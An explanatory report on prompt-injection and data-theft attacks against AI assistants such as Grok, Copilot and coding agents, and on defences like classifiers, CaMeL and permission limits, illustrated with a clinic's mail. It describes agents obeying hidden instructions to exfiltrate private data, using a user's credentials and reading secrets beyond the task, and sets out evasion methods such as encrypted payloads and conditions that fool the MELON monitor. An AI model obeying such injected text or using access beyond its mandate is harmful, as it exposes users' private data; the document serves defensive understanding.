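In August 2026 Rony Utevsky, a researcher at the security company Adversa AI, published an attack on xAI's assistant, Grok, that used encryption to hide its instructions from filters. The victim asked Grok to summarise a web page. According to Adversa AI's *Grok chat history leak* (2026), the page contained a block of encrypted text, the material needed to decrypt it, and directions for doing so.

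The encrypted block is unreadable to a filter that scans the page, because filters of this type classify text and don't run programs on it. Attackers had tried simpler disguises, such as swapping letters or using a standard encoding, but a language model can often decode those on its own. It can't do that with AES-256, a strong modern cipher, so Grok had to write and run a decryption program in its sandbox, the isolated computer it uses to run code.

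The attacker's instructions then appeared as the output of a program that Grok had just run. Adversa AI argues that Grok treated this output as more trustworthy than the same words on a web page. This explanation is plausible, given the evidence that models often misidentify where text comes from. The attack's success doesn't prove it, though, because Grok might have followed the instructions anyway once the filter had missed them.

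The data left through a web request. According to SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026), the hidden instructions had Grok build a supposed decryption key from the user's personal data and send it to an address the attacker controlled. Adversa AI reports that this could leak a user's full chat history. For the clinic, that would include every summary the administrator had requested, even if the mailbox was no longer connected.

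Adversa AI calls this a zero-click attack, but it required more of the victim than EchoLeak did, because the user had to choose to summarise the attacker's page. The company reported the flaw to xAI in June and could still reproduce it on 19 August. It also tried encrypted instructions on Google's Gemini. These got the model to produce content it normally refuses, but did not steal data. The success rate against Gemini had fallen sharply over the summer.

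### ReLeak: new features as new exits

*ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026), published on 3 December by the team that discovered EchoLeak, now called Cato AI Labs, reported three more zero-click ways to steal data through Copilot. Each began much as EchoLeak had, with an email that the victim didn't have to open. When the victim later asked Copilot an ordinary question, it retrieved the email and followed the instructions in it. Microsoft's injection filters did not stop any of the three attacks.

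The attacks differed in how the data left:

| Way out | How it worked | Date of fix |
|---|---|---|
| Python code | Copilot ran a program that sent data straight to an outside server | 17 September 2026 |
| Saved files | Copilot created a document containing a link with data in its address, and Microsoft's servers later followed the link | 11 November 2026 |
| Images | The browser loaded an image through Bing, which contacted the attacker's server | 15 November 2026 |

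The image route resembles SearchLeak's but needs no click. The saved-file route is more unusual because it worked without the victim's browser. Copilot could put the link in a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file and save it to the organisation's storage. *Письмо даже не нужно открывать* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian summary of the findings, reports that in tests Microsoft's background systems sent the data out one to eight minutes after the chat ended, without anyone having to open the file.

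Cato's researchers got data out of the sandbox for Python code, although Microsoft stated in its documentation that the sandbox allowed no network traffic in or out. Microsoft rated the flaw critical and raised its severity score from 7.4 to 8.6. A clinic that relied on the documentation would have been wrong about the most direct of the three routes, and would have had little chance of discovering the error itself.

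As with EchoLeak, Copilot could draw on private information that the victim had permission to see. Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, quotes Cato as saying that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. Cato sells security products and has an interest in saying this, but the reports support its main point. Microsoft closed each attack route researchers reported, while Copilot gained abilities, such as creating files and running code, that opened new ones.

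Cato reported the flaws to Microsoft between 29 July and 20 August, so the image route stayed open for at least 87 days after Microsoft learned of it. Microsoft made all the fixes on its own servers, so customers didn't have to install anything but couldn't apply the fixes sooner.

### Have criminals used these attacks?

Security researchers demonstrated EchoLeak, SearchLeak, the Grok attack and ReLeak on live products. The demonstrations show that theft was possible, but not that anyone exploited the flaws "in the wild", meaning against real victims.

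Microsoft said it had found no evidence that anyone had exploited EchoLeak (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Ravia makes the stronger claim that Microsoft had confirmed no customers were affected. Cato knew of no victims of ReLeak when it published. Varonis describes only its own test of SearchLeak, and SC Media's report on Grok mentions no victims.

Microsoft is well placed to look for attacks on Copilot because it runs the servers and can search their records. But finding no evidence of attacks doesn't prove that there were no victims, because these attacks leave few signs. EchoLeak's email could stay unread and out of Copilot's citations, and the stolen data passed through one of Microsoft's own services. An investigator would need to know which requests to look for and have logs from the period before the researchers reported the flaw.

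Researchers at Google, Forcepoint and Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, have searched public web pages for prompt injections and found examples. These are evidence that people are trying the technique outside laboratories, but much weaker evidence of how often it works, because a planted instruction does nothing until an assistant reads and obeys it, and the page doesn't record whether that happened. Scans of public pages also can't find injections in private mailboxes, where the clinic is most exposed.

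The lack of known victims so far is also a poor guide to future risk. EchoLeak required specialist knowledge of email filters, Markdown and several Microsoft services. For ReLeak, Cato's researchers supervised AI agents that wrote test cases, studied Copilot's refusals and adjusted the next attempt. Criminals can use agents in the same way and have no reason to report what they find.

If someone had used ReLeak's saved-file route against the clinic, the administrator would have received a normal summary of the referral letter. A few minutes later, the diagnosis would have left Microsoft's servers without crossing the clinic's network. Only Microsoft or the attacker would have had a record of it.

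## How well do defences against prompt injection work?

Copilot had filters against prompt injection when researchers built EchoLeak and ReLeak, and both attacks got past them. Filters are among the defences that are meant to stop the model from following an attacker's text. These defences stop many attacks, but an attacker who studies them and keeps trying usually gets through. Other defences limit what the model can do once an attacker has fooled it. Some of these limits can prevent a particular kind of theft entirely, but the assistant then completes fewer tasks.

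### Training, marking and filtering

Developers train models to give the most weight to the product's standing instructions, less to the user's request, and none to instructions in an email. Google DeepMind (2025) used an automated attacker to generate injections aimed at sensitive information, then trained Gemini to ignore them and carry out the user's request. It reports that attacks succeeded less often afterwards, with no significant effect on Gemini's normal work.

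Marking untrusted text doesn't require training the model. Spotlighting adds special markers to the prompt or encodes the retrieved text, which makes the text's origin clearer to the model. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the retrieved text, so the prompt ends with the request.

Classifiers can screen the model's output as well as its input, and products usually combine them with other measures. Google, for example, protects Gemini with classifiers, security reminders in the prompt, a filter that removes suspicious web addresses, requests for confirmation, and notices to the user.

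The training, the markers and the classifiers all depend on a model having learned to tell injected instructions from ordinary text, so the evidence that these defences work has to come from tests.

### Attackers who know the defence

Developers have often tested their defences on a fixed list of known attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) instead tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one. Ten dealt with prompt injection and two with jailbreaks, in which users try to get forbidden content out of a model.

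In the automated attacks, a program repeatedly proposed versions of the malicious text, tried them on the defended system, scored the results, and used the best versions to produce the next batch. In the search attack, a language model suggested the changes. In the reinforcement learning attack, the researchers also retrained that model as the scores came in.

| Defence against prompt injection | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
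|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text by origin | Over 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request at the end | Over 95% |
| StruQ | Trains the model to ignore instructions in the data part of its input | Every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Classify text as safe or unsafe | Over 90% |
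| PIGuard | Classifies text as safe or unsafe | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Tests whether the text stops a model from repeating a secret word | Every case tested |
| MELON | Runs the task again without the user's request and compares the actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

Several of these defences had looked excellent against fixed attacks. Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching let through as few as 1% of the attacks in a standard test, and MetaSecAlign's developers had reported a rate of 2% for theirs.

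An attacker can exploit the design of MELON, a defence that runs the model twice. If the clinic's assistant tries to send an email while summarising a letter, MELON runs the model again with a different, harmless request. If the model tries to send the same email, the letter must have caused it, and MELON raises an alarm. The researchers' program got around this by adding a condition to the malicious text, telling automated systems to disregard the instructions if they were only summarising a file. The model then didn't try to send the email in the second run, so MELON raised no alarm.

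Other successful attacks contained nothing that looked like an attack. One was presented as a company policy that required staff to log every calendar change by deleting a certain file.

People did even better than the programs. Over 500 participants in an online competition found 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on prompt sandwiching. On a selected set of scenarios and defences, the search program succeeded in 69% of cases, while the participants together succeeded in all of them.

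Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power and, for the classifiers, a confidence score after each try, so the 96% success rate is not an estimate of the chance that a stranger's first email to the clinic would work. They also used different tests for different defences, so the percentages can't be used to rank them. Their results do show that a near-zero success rate for old attacks is almost no evidence that a defence will stop a determined attacker. They still consider classifiers useful for stopping unsophisticated attackers.

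### What the newer figures measure

Some developers now publish results from adaptive tests. Anthropic gives detailed figures for Claude Fable 5.1 in its September 2026 system card, a safety report that accompanies new models. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the model's successor on 9 November.

Gray Swan, a security company, built a benchmark with the UK AI Security Institute, its American counterpart and several AI developers. It selected 1,804 attacks from its public competitions, favouring those that worked on many models, and ran them in 37 scenarios. Attackers succeeded against Anthropic's Fable 5.1 0.1% of the time with one attempt, 0.7% with ten and 1.0% with 15. Among other companies' models, Gemini 3.7 Flash did best, with a 9.2% attack success rate at 15 attempts, and most were between 24% and 53%. The comparison is imperfect because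 Anthropic's models ran with the company's standard misuse filters on, while the other models may or may not have had extra safeguards. The attacks were also fixed in advance.

Gray Swan's Shade tool is harder to withstand because it trains an attacker on the same scenarios it later tests on. In a separate browser test, Anthropic used attacks that had worked on an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. In each test, Anthropic measured the share of attempts that succeeded and counted the scenarios in which at least one did.

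| Test of Fable 5.1 | Attempts per scenario | Without added safeguards | With added safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, first Shade attacker | 200 | 9.26% of attempts, 31 of 40 scenarios | 2.05%, 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger Shade attacker | 200 | 56.87%, 38 of 40 | 12.80%, 36 of 40 |
| Operating a computer screen | 200 | 0.07%, 2 of 14 | 0.07%, 2 of 14 |
| Browsing the web | 10 | 2.64%, 10 of 110 | 0%, 0 of 110 |

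The added safeguards in the first three rows are probes that check the results of the model's tool calls for injected instructions. Against the stronger attacker, they cut successful attempts by more than three quarters but fully protected only two more scenarios. They help a lot against a single attempt but very little against an attacker who can try 200 times.

The clearest evidence that success rates depend heavily on the attacker comes from another model, Claude Opus 5. In the coding test without probes, the first Shade attacker succeeded in 2.68% of attempts. Gray Swan then trained a new attacker for longer and on more varied attacks, and its success rate was 90.93% with the same 40 scenarios and the same number of attempts. Anthropic regards the stronger test as much more favourable to the attacker than real life, since real attackers rarely know the exact system they face and risk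 detection each time they try. That argument is fair for a company's private coding tools but weaker for an assistant sold to the public, because an attacker can buy an account and practise on it.

Fable 5.1's coding results include answers from an older model, Opus 4.8, which takes over when a request sets off Anthropic's filter against misuse for hacking. This happened to about 64% of requests in the stronger test. Every successful attack was on a request that Opus 4.8 answered, and none were among the 2,826 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. That is encouraging, although the requests that set off the filter may have contained the more dangerous attacks. The filter also passed requests to a model that was less resistant to prompt injection.

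The safeguards in the browser test included a second classifier that checks the model's actions, and no attack succeeded in 1,100 attempts. By a common statistical rule, zero successes in n independent trials is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 3/n, or 0.27% here. Anthropic's testers also wrote the attacks against Opus 4.7, so the result doesn't cover attacks tailored to the new safeguards.

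Results from other companies are similar but less detailed. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports low failure rates when attackers typed their instructions directly, and higher rates when the attacks came through tools and outside content. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes a test closer to the clinic's situation. The attacker doesn't know what is in the conversation, so a single injection has to extract private information from many conversations.

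### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

A small chance of success per attempt can become a large one over many attempts. If each of n independent attempts succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At 0.5% per attempt, 200 attempts give the attacker about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

Real attempts are not independent, and the measured success rates are lower than the formula predicts. With probes on, the first Shade attacker succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 2.05% of attempts. At that rate, the formula predicts a break in about 98% of scenarios after 200 attempts, but the attacker broke 18 out of 40, or 45%. VentureBeat reported a similar gap for Claude Opus 4.6 when it operated a computer screen. A single attempt worked 17.8% of the time, which by the formula gives an 86% chance of success after ten attempts, but the measured rate was 78.6%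 even after 200.

The main reason is that some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. If 20 out of 40 scenarios are impossible to break and the other 20 give the attacker a 4.1% chance per attempt, the average success rate is 2.05%. After 200 attempts, nearly all of the weak scenarios have been broken and none of the strong ones, so the total stops at about half. For a given average, unevenness like this always makes the chance of at least one success lower than the formula gives. But a clinic whose set-up is one of the weak ones is still at high risk, and it can't tell from the average whether its set-up is weak.

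Learning works in the other direction, because p rises as an attacker adjusts to each failure.

The outcomes of attempts on different victims are also correlated. Anthropic gives the example of one malicious email that goes to a thousand inboxes and can compromise every assistant that summarises it. If each assistant had a 0.1% chance of obeying the email, the attacker would average about one victim per mailing. These chances would not be independent if a thousand clinics used the same product, because their assistants would be almost identical targets. Many mailings would then probably have no victims, and an occasional one would have hundreds.

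### CaMeL: making the plan before reading the letter

In 2025 Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published CaMeL, a design that doesn't need the model to recognise an attack. It builds on Willison's "Dual LLM" pattern, which uses separate models for taking actions and reading untrusted text, so that neither can do both.

For the clinic, the first step is a plan. A planning model receives the administrator's request and descriptions of the available tools, but no email. It writes a short program, which might look like this in simplified form:

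```
letter  = find_email("referral letter, new patient, Thursday")
summary = reader("Summarise this letter", letter)
show(summary)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program. It fetches the letter and stores it under the name `letter`. The planning model never receives the letter's contents, so nothing in the letter can make it add a line to the program.

Next, the interpreter passes the letter to the reader, a second model with no tools. If the letter contains an instruction to forward last week's mail, the reader cannot do so. At this step, an attacker can at most change the text that the reader returns.

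That can still be enough to steal data. Suppose the administrator asks the assistant to send the summary to the specialist named in the letter. The plan now rightly includes sending one email, but a forged letter can supply the attacker's address. CaMeL therefore labels every value. *CaMeLoT* (2026), an extension of CaMeL, explains that these labels record where the value came from and who may read it, and that values calculated from others carry a record of what went into them. The summary comes from a patient's letter, so its label might allow only clinic staff and approved specialists to read it.

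Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small piece of code that checks the call and its labels and returns "allow" or "deny". Here it would deny a call that sends the summary to an address outside the approved list. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) uses a changed recipient address as its example of an attack that CaMeL blocks by design.

The guarantee is therefore fairly precise. Untrusted text can't add new actions to the plan, and it can't send data anywhere the policy forbids, provided that the interpreter has no bugs and somebody has written a good policy. Several things remain possible:

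- A forged or altered letter can make the summary false. If the reader follows an instruction to leave out a penicillin allergy, showing the result to the administrator is still a permitted action.
- Untrusted text can choose between actions already in the plan. If the program says to book an urgent appointment when the letter describes an emergency, an attacker can describe one.
- The summary could contain an image whose web address carries the diagnosis, as in EchoLeak. The product has to treat displaying an image as an outgoing request and check it, or strip images out.

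CaMeL also struggles with requests such as "do whatever this letter asks", because nobody can write the plan without reading the letter.

### What CaMeL costs, and where it breaks

The AgentDojo benchmark has 97 ordinary tasks and 35 attacker goals across office work, banking, Slack messaging and travel booking. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* reports that the defence CaMeL eliminated nearly all of AgentDojo's attacks while completing a comparable number of tasks. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL on a version of the benchmark in which a coordinating agent hands work to specialised agents. Averaged over five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% of the time when each agent used it.

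Those attacks were fixed, so the percentages should be treated with as much suspicion as any other low score. GPT-5.5 scored 0% without CaMeL, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against reading that as immunity. CaMeL's design is a better argument for it than the scores, because the planner never receives the attacker's message and so can't be influenced by a more refined version of it.

On a separate set of 112 industrial tasks, CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points. For the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Fable 5, the drop was 13.4 points, which suggests that it will shrink as models get better at planning. Developers also had to describe the exact format of every tool's results in advance, because the planner has to write code to handle those results without access to them. The researchers ran all these tests with no policies switched on, so the figures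 leave out any useful actions that a strict policy would have blocked.

Peters-Gill and colleagues also found that an injection can get past CaMeL when agents pass requests to each other. They linked three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked them to send a colleague a summary of job applicants on Slack. The database contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outside address. The instruction didn't affect the agent that read the database or the coordinator. But the coordinator pasted the summary into its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. The messaging agent's planner read the planted instruction and added an email to the attacker.

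They call this "boundary laundering" and prove that, under mild assumptions about what users may ask for, any such hierarchy of two or more agents is vulnerable if even one tool returns untrusted text. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, resembles a parameterised query. One agent sends another a trusted instruction and, separately, a set of values that the receiving planner can't read. The interpreter rejects any instruction built from tool results. No attack in the benchmark succeeded against multi-CaMeL, and it lowered performance on the industrial tasks by a further 3.2 points.

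A clinic buying an assistant made of several agents therefore can't infer much from a statement that each of them is secure.

### Simpler limits

Few products need every part of CaMeL. Luca Beurer-Kellner and colleagues published six design patterns for securing agents in 2025, all based on the rule that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a harmful action. CaMeL's approach of writing a program first is one of them. The most restrictive pattern lets the model choose from a fixed menu of actions without seeing the results, which is very safe but useless for summarising a letter. Another gives each document to a separate model with no tools and accepts only a narrow answer, such as "urgent" or "routine". A malicious letter can then cause its own misclassification, but it can't affect how the assistant handles the other letters.

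Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", also from 2025, limits an agent to two of three properties in one session: exposure to untrusted input, access to private data or sensitive systems, and the power to change things or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should work under supervision, for example with a person approving its actions. The rule resembles Willison's lethal trifecta but also covers damage that involves no data theft, such as deleting appointments.

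The clinic's summariser reads strangers' mail and has access to private data, so under Meta's rule it may not send anything out or change anything. The rule is easy to apply in principle, but it relies on a complete list of the agent's abilities, including hidden ones such as loading images. An agent that satisfies the rule can still do harm. For example, one that reads outside mail and manages a calendar, but has no access to patient records, could fill the calendar with false bookings.

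The most direct defence against data theft is to block outgoing connections. If no request can leave the system, an injected instruction can't send a diagnosis out, however well the attacker words it. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting introduced in February 2026 for people and organisations at high risk, takes this approach. It restricts web browsing to stored copies of pages, so browsing doesn't send live requests to outside sites. It also turns off some features that OpenAI can't make safe enough. Administrators decide which connected apps remain available.

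The attacker can still influence what ChatGPT tells the user, because stored pages, like live ones, can contain injections. Data could also leave through any app that stays connected. A block only works on the routes it actually covers, as Cato's researchers found with Copilot's Python sandbox.

### Asking the user first

Many products ask the user to approve risky actions. A confirmation box can stop an injected email from leaving the clinic if it shows the real recipient and full contents, and the administrator reads them. It doesn't stop actions that the product takes without asking, like loading an image.

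The weak point of approval prompts is the administrator's attention. Suppose they approve 50 actions a day and one in 10,000 is malicious. A malicious request then appears about once in 200 working days, by which time the administrator is used to clicking "Allow". The attacker can also make the request look legitimate. One attack in Nasr and colleagues' tests presented the malicious steps as a credential check required before the system could carry out the user's request, and a busy person might well approve that. Asking for approval only for actions such as sending patient data to a new address would probably get more careful answers.

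Anthropic has moved some of this work to software. Claude Code now defaults to "auto mode", which combines the probes with a classifier that blocks tool calls it flags as dangerous. Anthropic argues that an attack has to defeat both layers independently. If each layer missed 10% of attacks and their failures were independent, only 1% would get past both. But Nasr and colleagues found single messages that fooled a model and its detector together, and combining several detectors did not stop them. Auto mode doesn't become less careful after thousands of requests, but an attacker can rehearse against the classifier in a way that isn't possible with the clinic's administrator.

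## What changes when an assistant acts with a user's accounts?

The harm an assistant can do depends on which accounts it can use. The clinic's assistant needs to read one email once to summarise the referral letter. But its credential, the key or token that proves its right to enter, usually opens the whole mailbox and may keep working for months. Anyone who takes control of the assistant can use all of that access. Private data can also leak without an attack.

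### How an assistant gets its authority

| Source of authority | What the assistant uses | What it can usually reach | How to withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OAuth token | A token the service issues after the user approves a list of permissions | Everything those permissions cover, such as all mail | Disconnect the app in the account's settings |
| API key | A long password for programs, kept in a file or in the computer's environment variables (settings that programs can read) | Whatever the key allows, often the whole account | Replace the key |
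| Browser session | The cookie that keeps the user signed in to a website | Nearly everything the user can do on that site | Sign out of the session |
| Company search index | A searchable index of the organisation's files, filtered by each user's permissions | Every file the user may open | Correct the permissions on the files |

Mail providers offer broad permissions such as "read mail" and "send mail", but none that covers only Thursday's referral letter, so the clinic has to approve far more access than the task needs. Developers also have a reason to ask for too much, because a missing permission breaks a feature and an unused one causes them no problems. *Lost in Permissions* (Longo, Verna and colleagues, 2026) compared the permissions that outside apps for Microsoft 365 request with what the apps are supposed to do. Many of the apps requested rights over a whole organisation, such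 as permission to read and change its entire directory.

An agent on a user's own computer may not have to ask for access to the user's accounts. *Your Coding Agent Found Your AWS Credentials* (Smith, 2026) describes an engineer who was doing design work with an agent while signed in to AWS. The agent needed details of the company's AWS systems, so it used the engineer's sign-in. The story comes from an early customer of HYPR, which sells a product for controlling agents, but it is plausible because a program can normally use the credentials of the person who starts it.

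AWS's logs would attribute the agent's requests to the engineer, because a service records the account behind a credential. If the assistant connects through OAuth, the log may also record the app, so an investigator can separate the assistant's activity from the user's. The two can look identical when the assistant uses the user's own sign-in or browser session. If the referral letter leaked, the clinic might learn only that it was opened from the administrator's account. The log wouldn't show whether the administrator asked for the letter, the assistant chose to read it, or a stranger's email caused the assistant to fetch it.

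Personal agents need especially broad access because they run errands across many services. OpenAI's Dots can browse the web, send email and buy things on their own initiative through whatever accounts the user connects, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026). OpenAI opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month on 2 December 2026. Meta's competing agent, Muse, had more than 10 million users in the United States and Canada by late October. OpenClaw, an open-source agent released in November 2025, runs on the user's computer. Krebs on Security (2026) describes such agents as having access to the computer, its files and the user's online services.

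These agents combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally, which Willison calls the lethal trifecta. If the administrator connected a work mailbox to one, the clinic's letters would be at risk.

### Files that people could open but never found

Oversharing means giving people access to files they don't need. Someone might share a folder with the whole organisation to save time, and this may do no harm for years because nobody knows where the folder is. An assistant searches everything its user has permission to open, so a question about holiday pay can bring up a spreadsheet of salaries. In late 2024, according to a news report cited in *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025), Copilot customers discovered that it could let them read personnel documents and chief executives' emails.

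NHS England's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* warns health organisations that Copilot may bring up data that users should not have access to or did not know they could open. Organisations on the NHS.net Connect service share one Microsoft system, so a file that one leaves public may appear in another's searches. NHS England says that Copilot should not access patient record systems, but it recognises that Outlook may contain emails about patients. Copilot can therefore reach referral letters in a clinic's email even if it cannot access the clinic's medical records.

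Measurements of oversharing come mostly from companies that sell a remedy, such as Concentric AI. According to Concentric AI figures reported in Help Net Security's *GenAI is exposing sensitive data at scale*, Copilot accessed an average of nearly three million sensitive records per organisation in the first half of 2025, and each organisation had just over 3,000 user interactions with it. If both figures cover the same period, that is about 1,000 records per interaction, so most of those records probably never appeared on anyone's screen. The figures are good evidence that assistants reach a lot of sensitive data, but they don't measure how often people learn things they shouldn't.

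Microsoft offers tools for finding overshared files. According to Microsoft, a weekly check covers the 100 most active sites in an organisation's SharePoint by default. Those sites are a sensible place to start, but the check will probably miss forgotten folders.

Organisations can also label an email as confidential and set a policy that makes Copilot skip it. In January 2026, Microsoft identified a fault that made Copilot Chat summarise labelled emails in users' Sent Items and Drafts folders. Microsoft told ITPro that it had corrected the fault and that nobody had gained access to information they weren't already allowed to see (*Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*). But the policy was meant to keep those emails out of Copilot even when the user could open them.

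Inboxes were unaffected, but TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* points out that the two affected folders presumably held whole threads, including incoming mail. If the administrator had forwarded a confidential referral letter to a specialist, Copilot would have skipped the original in the inbox but could have summarised the copy in Sent Items. A label works only if every part of the product enforces it, so moving a file somewhere the assistant can't reach is more reliable.

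### Passwords that leak without an attacker

Coding agents write and run software on computers that often contain passwords, because developers keep credentials for databases and other services in configuration files. An agent connecting a program to a database may open such a file just to look up a setting's name, and everything it reads, including any passwords, then becomes part of the prompt.

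*'I leaked secrets': An AI agent confessed to its own data leak* (Udinmwen, November 2026) describes an agent that failed to find a configuration file during a routine code review. It collected the computer's environment variables instead, and over 10 sessions it repeatedly read entire configuration files, exposing live passwords and tokens for a personnel system. The article is tagged with the name of a commercial security product, NordLayer AI Scout, so it may be meant to promote that product. A single case also doesn't show how often this happens.

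A small experiment by the developer Roleke gives better evidence of the mechanism. Roleke planted realistic fake secrets in six software projects and recorded everything that coding agents, including Codex and Claude Code, sent to OpenAI and Anthropic. When the prompt asked for help setting up the project, every agent sent at least one secret from each project on every run. A password sent to an inference provider is much less exposed than one on a public website, but it may be stored in the provider's logs, and the developer may never know it was sent.

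Some secrets become public through an assistant's settings file. Claude Code normally asks before it runs a command. If the user chooses "Yes, and don't ask again", it saves a rule in this file, sometimes including the exact command and any password in it. If the user later publishes the project on GitHub, the file may be published too. The Hacker News' *Claude Code's “Don't Ask Again” File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026) reports that the security company Apiiro found 104,185 public copies of this file. About 1.1% (1,122) held at least one secret, and one contained the owner's password for a medical-records database.

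Apiiro did not test whether the secrets still worked, but one company confirmed that its key did. Claude Code tries to keep the file private by setting the developer's own computer to leave it out of published projects, but this has no effect on a file that is already in the project. Deleting the file later doesn't help much, because GitHub keeps older versions and other people may have copied the project. Apiiro advises developers to replace every exposed secret before cleaning up the project.

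Images can leak in the same way. In *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos*, Markovic (2026) reports that agents posted more than 13,000 screenshots from over 300 organisations and that some showed billing records.

These leaks also happen without AI. According to Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories*, the security company GitGuardian counted about 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub code in 2025 and found that AI-assisted code leaked them at roughly twice the usual rate. The agents may not cause the whole difference, since people who rely on them may also be less experienced or in more of a hurry to publish.

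### Memories that outlast the session

In August 2026, Varonis, the data security company behind SearchLeak, also published an attack on the consumer version of Copilot. *CoSnitch* (2026) describes three linked flaws, which Microsoft lists together as CVE-2026-24301.

The first flaw let a link run a prompt as soon as Copilot's page opened. The researchers found the undocumented setting that made this possible by asking Copilot about itself. The setting's name appeared in Copilot's answers, along with the incorrect claim that prompts could not run automatically.

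The second flaw let the prompt make Copilot search the victim's connected accounts, put the results into a web address and open that address. In one test, Copilot retrieved an email containing a password in plain text. The attack continued even if the victim closed the page immediately.

The third flaw affected Copilot's memory and did not need the special link. The victim asked Copilot to summarise a web page where the attacker had hidden text disguised as a configuration update. Copilot saved the attacker's instruction to its memory and gave the victim an ordinary-looking summary.

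A poisoned memory lasts because the product stores it as text and supplies it to the model in later conversations, even after the original page is gone. The usual ways to shut out an intruder, such as changing a password or signing out every device, don't help because the attacker doesn't need to get back in. Varonis found that the instruction stayed until the user opened the memory settings and deleted it. A false memory in the clinic's assistant could put the wrong phone number for a specialist into every summary, including summaries of genuine letters.

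Microsoft learned of CoSnitch in December 2025 and fixed it on 18 August 2026. It rated the flaw 8.8 out of 10, according to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*, and told customers they did not need to do anything. Varonis has seen no evidence of real attacks, but argues that victims would be hard to find because a memory change leaves no trace that ordinary security tools would notice. Stopping new injections doesn't necessarily delete old ones, so stored memories are worth reviewing.

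Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* describes attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot, the business version of Copilot, that combined persistent memory with data theft. Microsoft has since patched the flaws (CVE-2026-24299).

### Companies and code in between

An outside company that holds access tokens for many customers is an attractive target. Salesloft's Drift, an AI chat agent for company websites, connected to customers' accounts at Salesforce, where businesses keep records of their clients. In August 2025, attackers used OAuth tokens stolen from Drift to copy data from those accounts. Google's threat intelligence researchers reported that the attackers searched the data for more credentials, such as AWS keys and passwords, and that more than 700 organisations may have been affected.

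Salesforce accepted the attackers' requests as Drift's because they carried tokens showing that the customer had already signed in and approved the connection. The attackers did not have to trick a language model or get past a login page, so a customer with strong passwords and careful staff could still lose its data. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens on 20 August, after more than a week of thefts.

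Tools can also be a weak point. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in late 2024, is a common standard for connecting AI applications to tools. An MCP server is a program that offers tools through this standard, and anyone can publish one in the public registry. A malicious server can attack through its tool descriptions, which enter the model's context and can contain injected instructions ("tool poisoning"), or through its code, which handles whatever data the model sends to it.

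In September 2025, the security company Koi Security reported that postmark-mcp, an unofficial tool for sending email, had started sending a hidden copy of every message to an outside address. Its first 15 versions had worked normally, so a clinic that checked one of those versions before installing it would have found nothing wrong.

*Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) measured how often servers change in this way. Of the 8,900 servers in the registry with more than one version, 40.6% had changed their description or destination while keeping the same identifiers, and 370 had moved to a different host. Most moves were probably routine, but neither the registry nor the user's software can distinguish a routine move from a takeover. The registry also keeps no record of changes to the tools themselves.

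Kraishan's scan of 14,353 servers' source code found no overt tool poisoning, although it would have missed disguised instructions. Carelessness was far more common. After correcting for false alarms, Kraishan estimated that 6.8% of servers were open to the network without proper protection. About 0.5% forwarded a user's token to another service, whose logs would then record the server's actions as the user's.

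*Exposed by Design* (2026) tested 414 servers that were live on the internet and found that 91.8% lacked OAuth authentication. Some of these servers may offer only public information, which doesn't need a login, but the tests also found 68 reportable flaws. Such weaknesses matter more when tools can change something in the outside world. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) cites an analysis of 177,436 tools in which tools of this kind grew from 27% to 65% of tool usage between November 2024 and February 2026.

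Attackers can also tamper with the ordinary software inside an AI product. LiteLLM is a package that lets programs use many companies' models through one interface. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions on PyPI, the main public repository of Python software. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), these versions were available for about 40 minutes and contained code that searched computers for cloud keys, database passwords and other credentials, then sent them to an address resembling LiteLLM's own. Willison (2026) lists dozens of places the code searched, including command histories and cryptocurrency wallets.

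LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer traced the attack to Trivy, a security scanner the company ran while preparing releases (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026, *Security Townhall Updates*). LiteLLM's systems had not specified which version of Trivy to use, so they ran one that attackers had tampered with. The scanner could read LiteLLM's long-lived publishing passwords because they were in the same environment.

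People who used LiteLLM's official ready-made image were safe because the image fixed the version of every package. Others received the malicious code without choosing LiteLLM, since some agent frameworks and MCP servers install it automatically. Similarly, a clinic would probably never install LiteLLM itself, and might not know that the company selling its assistant had.

### Reducing what the assistant can do

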